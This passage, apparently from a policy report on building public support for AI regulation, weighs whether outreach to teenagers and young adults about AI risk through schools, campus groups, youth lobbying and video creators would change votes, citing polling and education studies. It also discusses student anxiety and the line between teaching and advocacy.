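Generational change could also work against regulation. About 3 million Americans die each year, most of them old, and older people vote at higher rates than younger people. If young people are more in favor of continued development, as the Bryson Gillette result weakly suggests, support for strict rules would slowly fall as they replace older voters. The shift in mood since 2025 makes this less likely, but nobody knows whether the shift will last.

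Adults under 30 are a larger audience than children for the next presidential election. They made up about 14% of voters in the 2024 exit poll, more than five times the share that new adults are likely to have in 2028. But many of them don't vote. Peck and Talev report that shortly before the midterms, only a third of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they would definitely vote, down from 40% in 2022. John Della Volpe, who directs the Harvard poll, told the Harvard Gazette that this generation still votes at higher rates than earlier ones did at the same age.

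The young people most likely to vote lean Democratic. Half of young Democrats said they would definitely vote, compared with 34% of young Republicans. A campaign that measured its success by young people's votes would have reason to focus on Democrats, which could hasten the party divide over AI that safety groups want to avoid.

### Where young people hear about politics

Navigator Research's *Anything But Apathy, Young Americans Digest and Dissect Politics Differently* (2026) finds that 40% of Gen Z adults call politics very important to their identity, compared with roughly 30% in most older groups. But many young adults wait for news to reach them. Half of adults under 35 actively look for news, while 68% of those aged 55 and over do. Gen Z adults are also more likely to rely on social media for news, at 53% compared with 21% of baby boomers.

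Video creators are better placed to reach young people than newspapers and local television, where older people mostly get their news. But it is hard to control who sees a video on AI risk, because that depends on a recommendation system, which may mostly show it to people who have watched similar videos.

Facebook, TikTok and Instagram are the main platforms. Navigator reports that 82% of Gen Z and 81% of baby boomers use TikTok daily. These are probably percentages of each generation's TikTok users, so they don't show that TikTok reaches both generations equally.

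Chatbots are a smaller source so far. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters planned to ask one for political information, and that young voters were among the most likely to do so.

### What outreach to the young looks like

Schools reach the most teenagers, but their lessons on AI mostly teach how to use it well. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for AI literacy. It covers using, creating with, managing and designing AI, as well as AI's social and ethical effects. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029, which should show what pupils know, but not whether lessons changed their politics.

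Gallup found that the share of American pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year. Pupils can learn from such rules when they may use a chatbot for homework without learning anything about how companies test dangerous systems.

Campus groups such as the Harvard AI Safety Student Team run reading groups and talks. Much of their work prepares students for careers in the field, so counting changed votes would miss its main purpose. Two people from a campus AI safety group co-wrote the Harvard undergraduate survey.

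Some young people campaign directly, and they can lobby legislators before they are old enough to vote. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group, in 2020 when she was 15. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a narrower transparency law that he signed in 2025. Encode had adult and institutional allies on both bills, so it's hard to say how much difference it made.

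Outreach through video creators, such as the Frame Fellowship and ControlAI's sponsored videos, probably reaches the most young adults. But view counts don't show viewers' ages or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

Few studies have evaluated this kind of outreach. Only four of the 89 participants in the survey at Soares's Harvard talk were undergraduates. No published study seems to have randomly assigned pupils or students to lessons on severe AI risk and followed them for a year. A school system could run one cheaply by teaching half its classes in autumn and the other half in spring. The researchers should measure knowledge, anxiety and support for regulation. They should also ask about a balanced list of AI's benefits, to check that the lessons didn't simply make pupils gloomy.

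### Does early education last?

The case for teaching people young rests partly on research into voting. In *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2023) found that the political events Americans experience between the ages of about 14 and 24 have the strongest influence on their later party preferences. But those events were presidencies that lasted years and dominated the news, and a lesson or a video is a much weaker experience.

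Studies of education itself give mixed results. Gill, Tilley and colleagues (2018) evaluated Democracy Prep, a network of charter schools that makes civic participation central to its teaching. They compared children who won places by lottery with those who lost. Enrolment raised later voter registration by about 16 percentage points and voting by about 12. The effect is large and lasting, but it came from years at such a school.

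DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American pupils to refuse drugs, had less encouraging results. Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999) followed about 1,000 people for ten years and found that the programme had no effect on their drug use. AI risk education would more likely resemble DARE in scale, since few schools could give it more than a few hours.

#### Too late to matter?

A 13-year-old in November 2026 can't vote for president until 2032. If governments and companies make the main decisions about advanced AI before then, a lesson about AI safety won't affect those decisions through her vote, even if she never forgets it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that important decisions remain open in 2032, and a quarter of the lesson's effect survives until then. Then, on average, only 10% of the original effect would count. Both numbers are guesses, but people who expect superintelligence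 within a few years, as many in AI safety do, should put them lower. Their forecasts are therefore a reason to spend money on adults first.

Children can influence politics before they can vote, through their parents. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which middle-school pupils in North Carolina had lessons on climate change. Their parents became more concerned than parents in a control group, and the effect was strongest among conservatives and fathers. Similar lessons on AI could build on conversations that many families already have. According to Gallup, 59% of pupils have talked to their parents about AI, and 83% of those conversations covered its possible impact on the world, which means about half of all pupils have discussed that impact with their parents.

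It is unclear whether the climate result would carry over to AI, because those pupils studied local effects on the coast and its wildlife. If a child comes home with a forecast of human extinction, her parents may worry about the school rather than about AI.

#### Fear and advocacy

Teaching children about catastrophe could harm them even if the facts are right. The nearest evidence again comes from climate change. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The survey can't show that lessons caused this, and people may reasonably worry about a real danger. But a child who is told that AI might kill everyone can do little about it, and 42% of Gen Z already feel anxious about AI.

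The case for a careful AI safety course at university doesn't justify the same course in primary school. University students choose their courses and can argue with a speaker, whereas ten-year-olds have to attend school and tend to believe their teachers.

Parents may also object that schools are recruiting their children to a cause. English law forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way. In 2007 a parent went to court over the government's plan to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. The judge accepted the film's central claims but found nine errors or exaggerations, and he let schools show it with guidance for teachers.

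Lessons on AI risk would be harder to defend in such a case, because AI researchers disagree far more about the risk of extinction than climate scientists do about warming. A teacher can safely explain what AI systems have done in tests, how researchers' forecasts differ and what rules governments have proposed. Asking pupils to sign a petition for a pause would be advocacy. Safety groups that write school materials would do better to let teachers with no stake in the issue edit them, and to disclose who paid for them.
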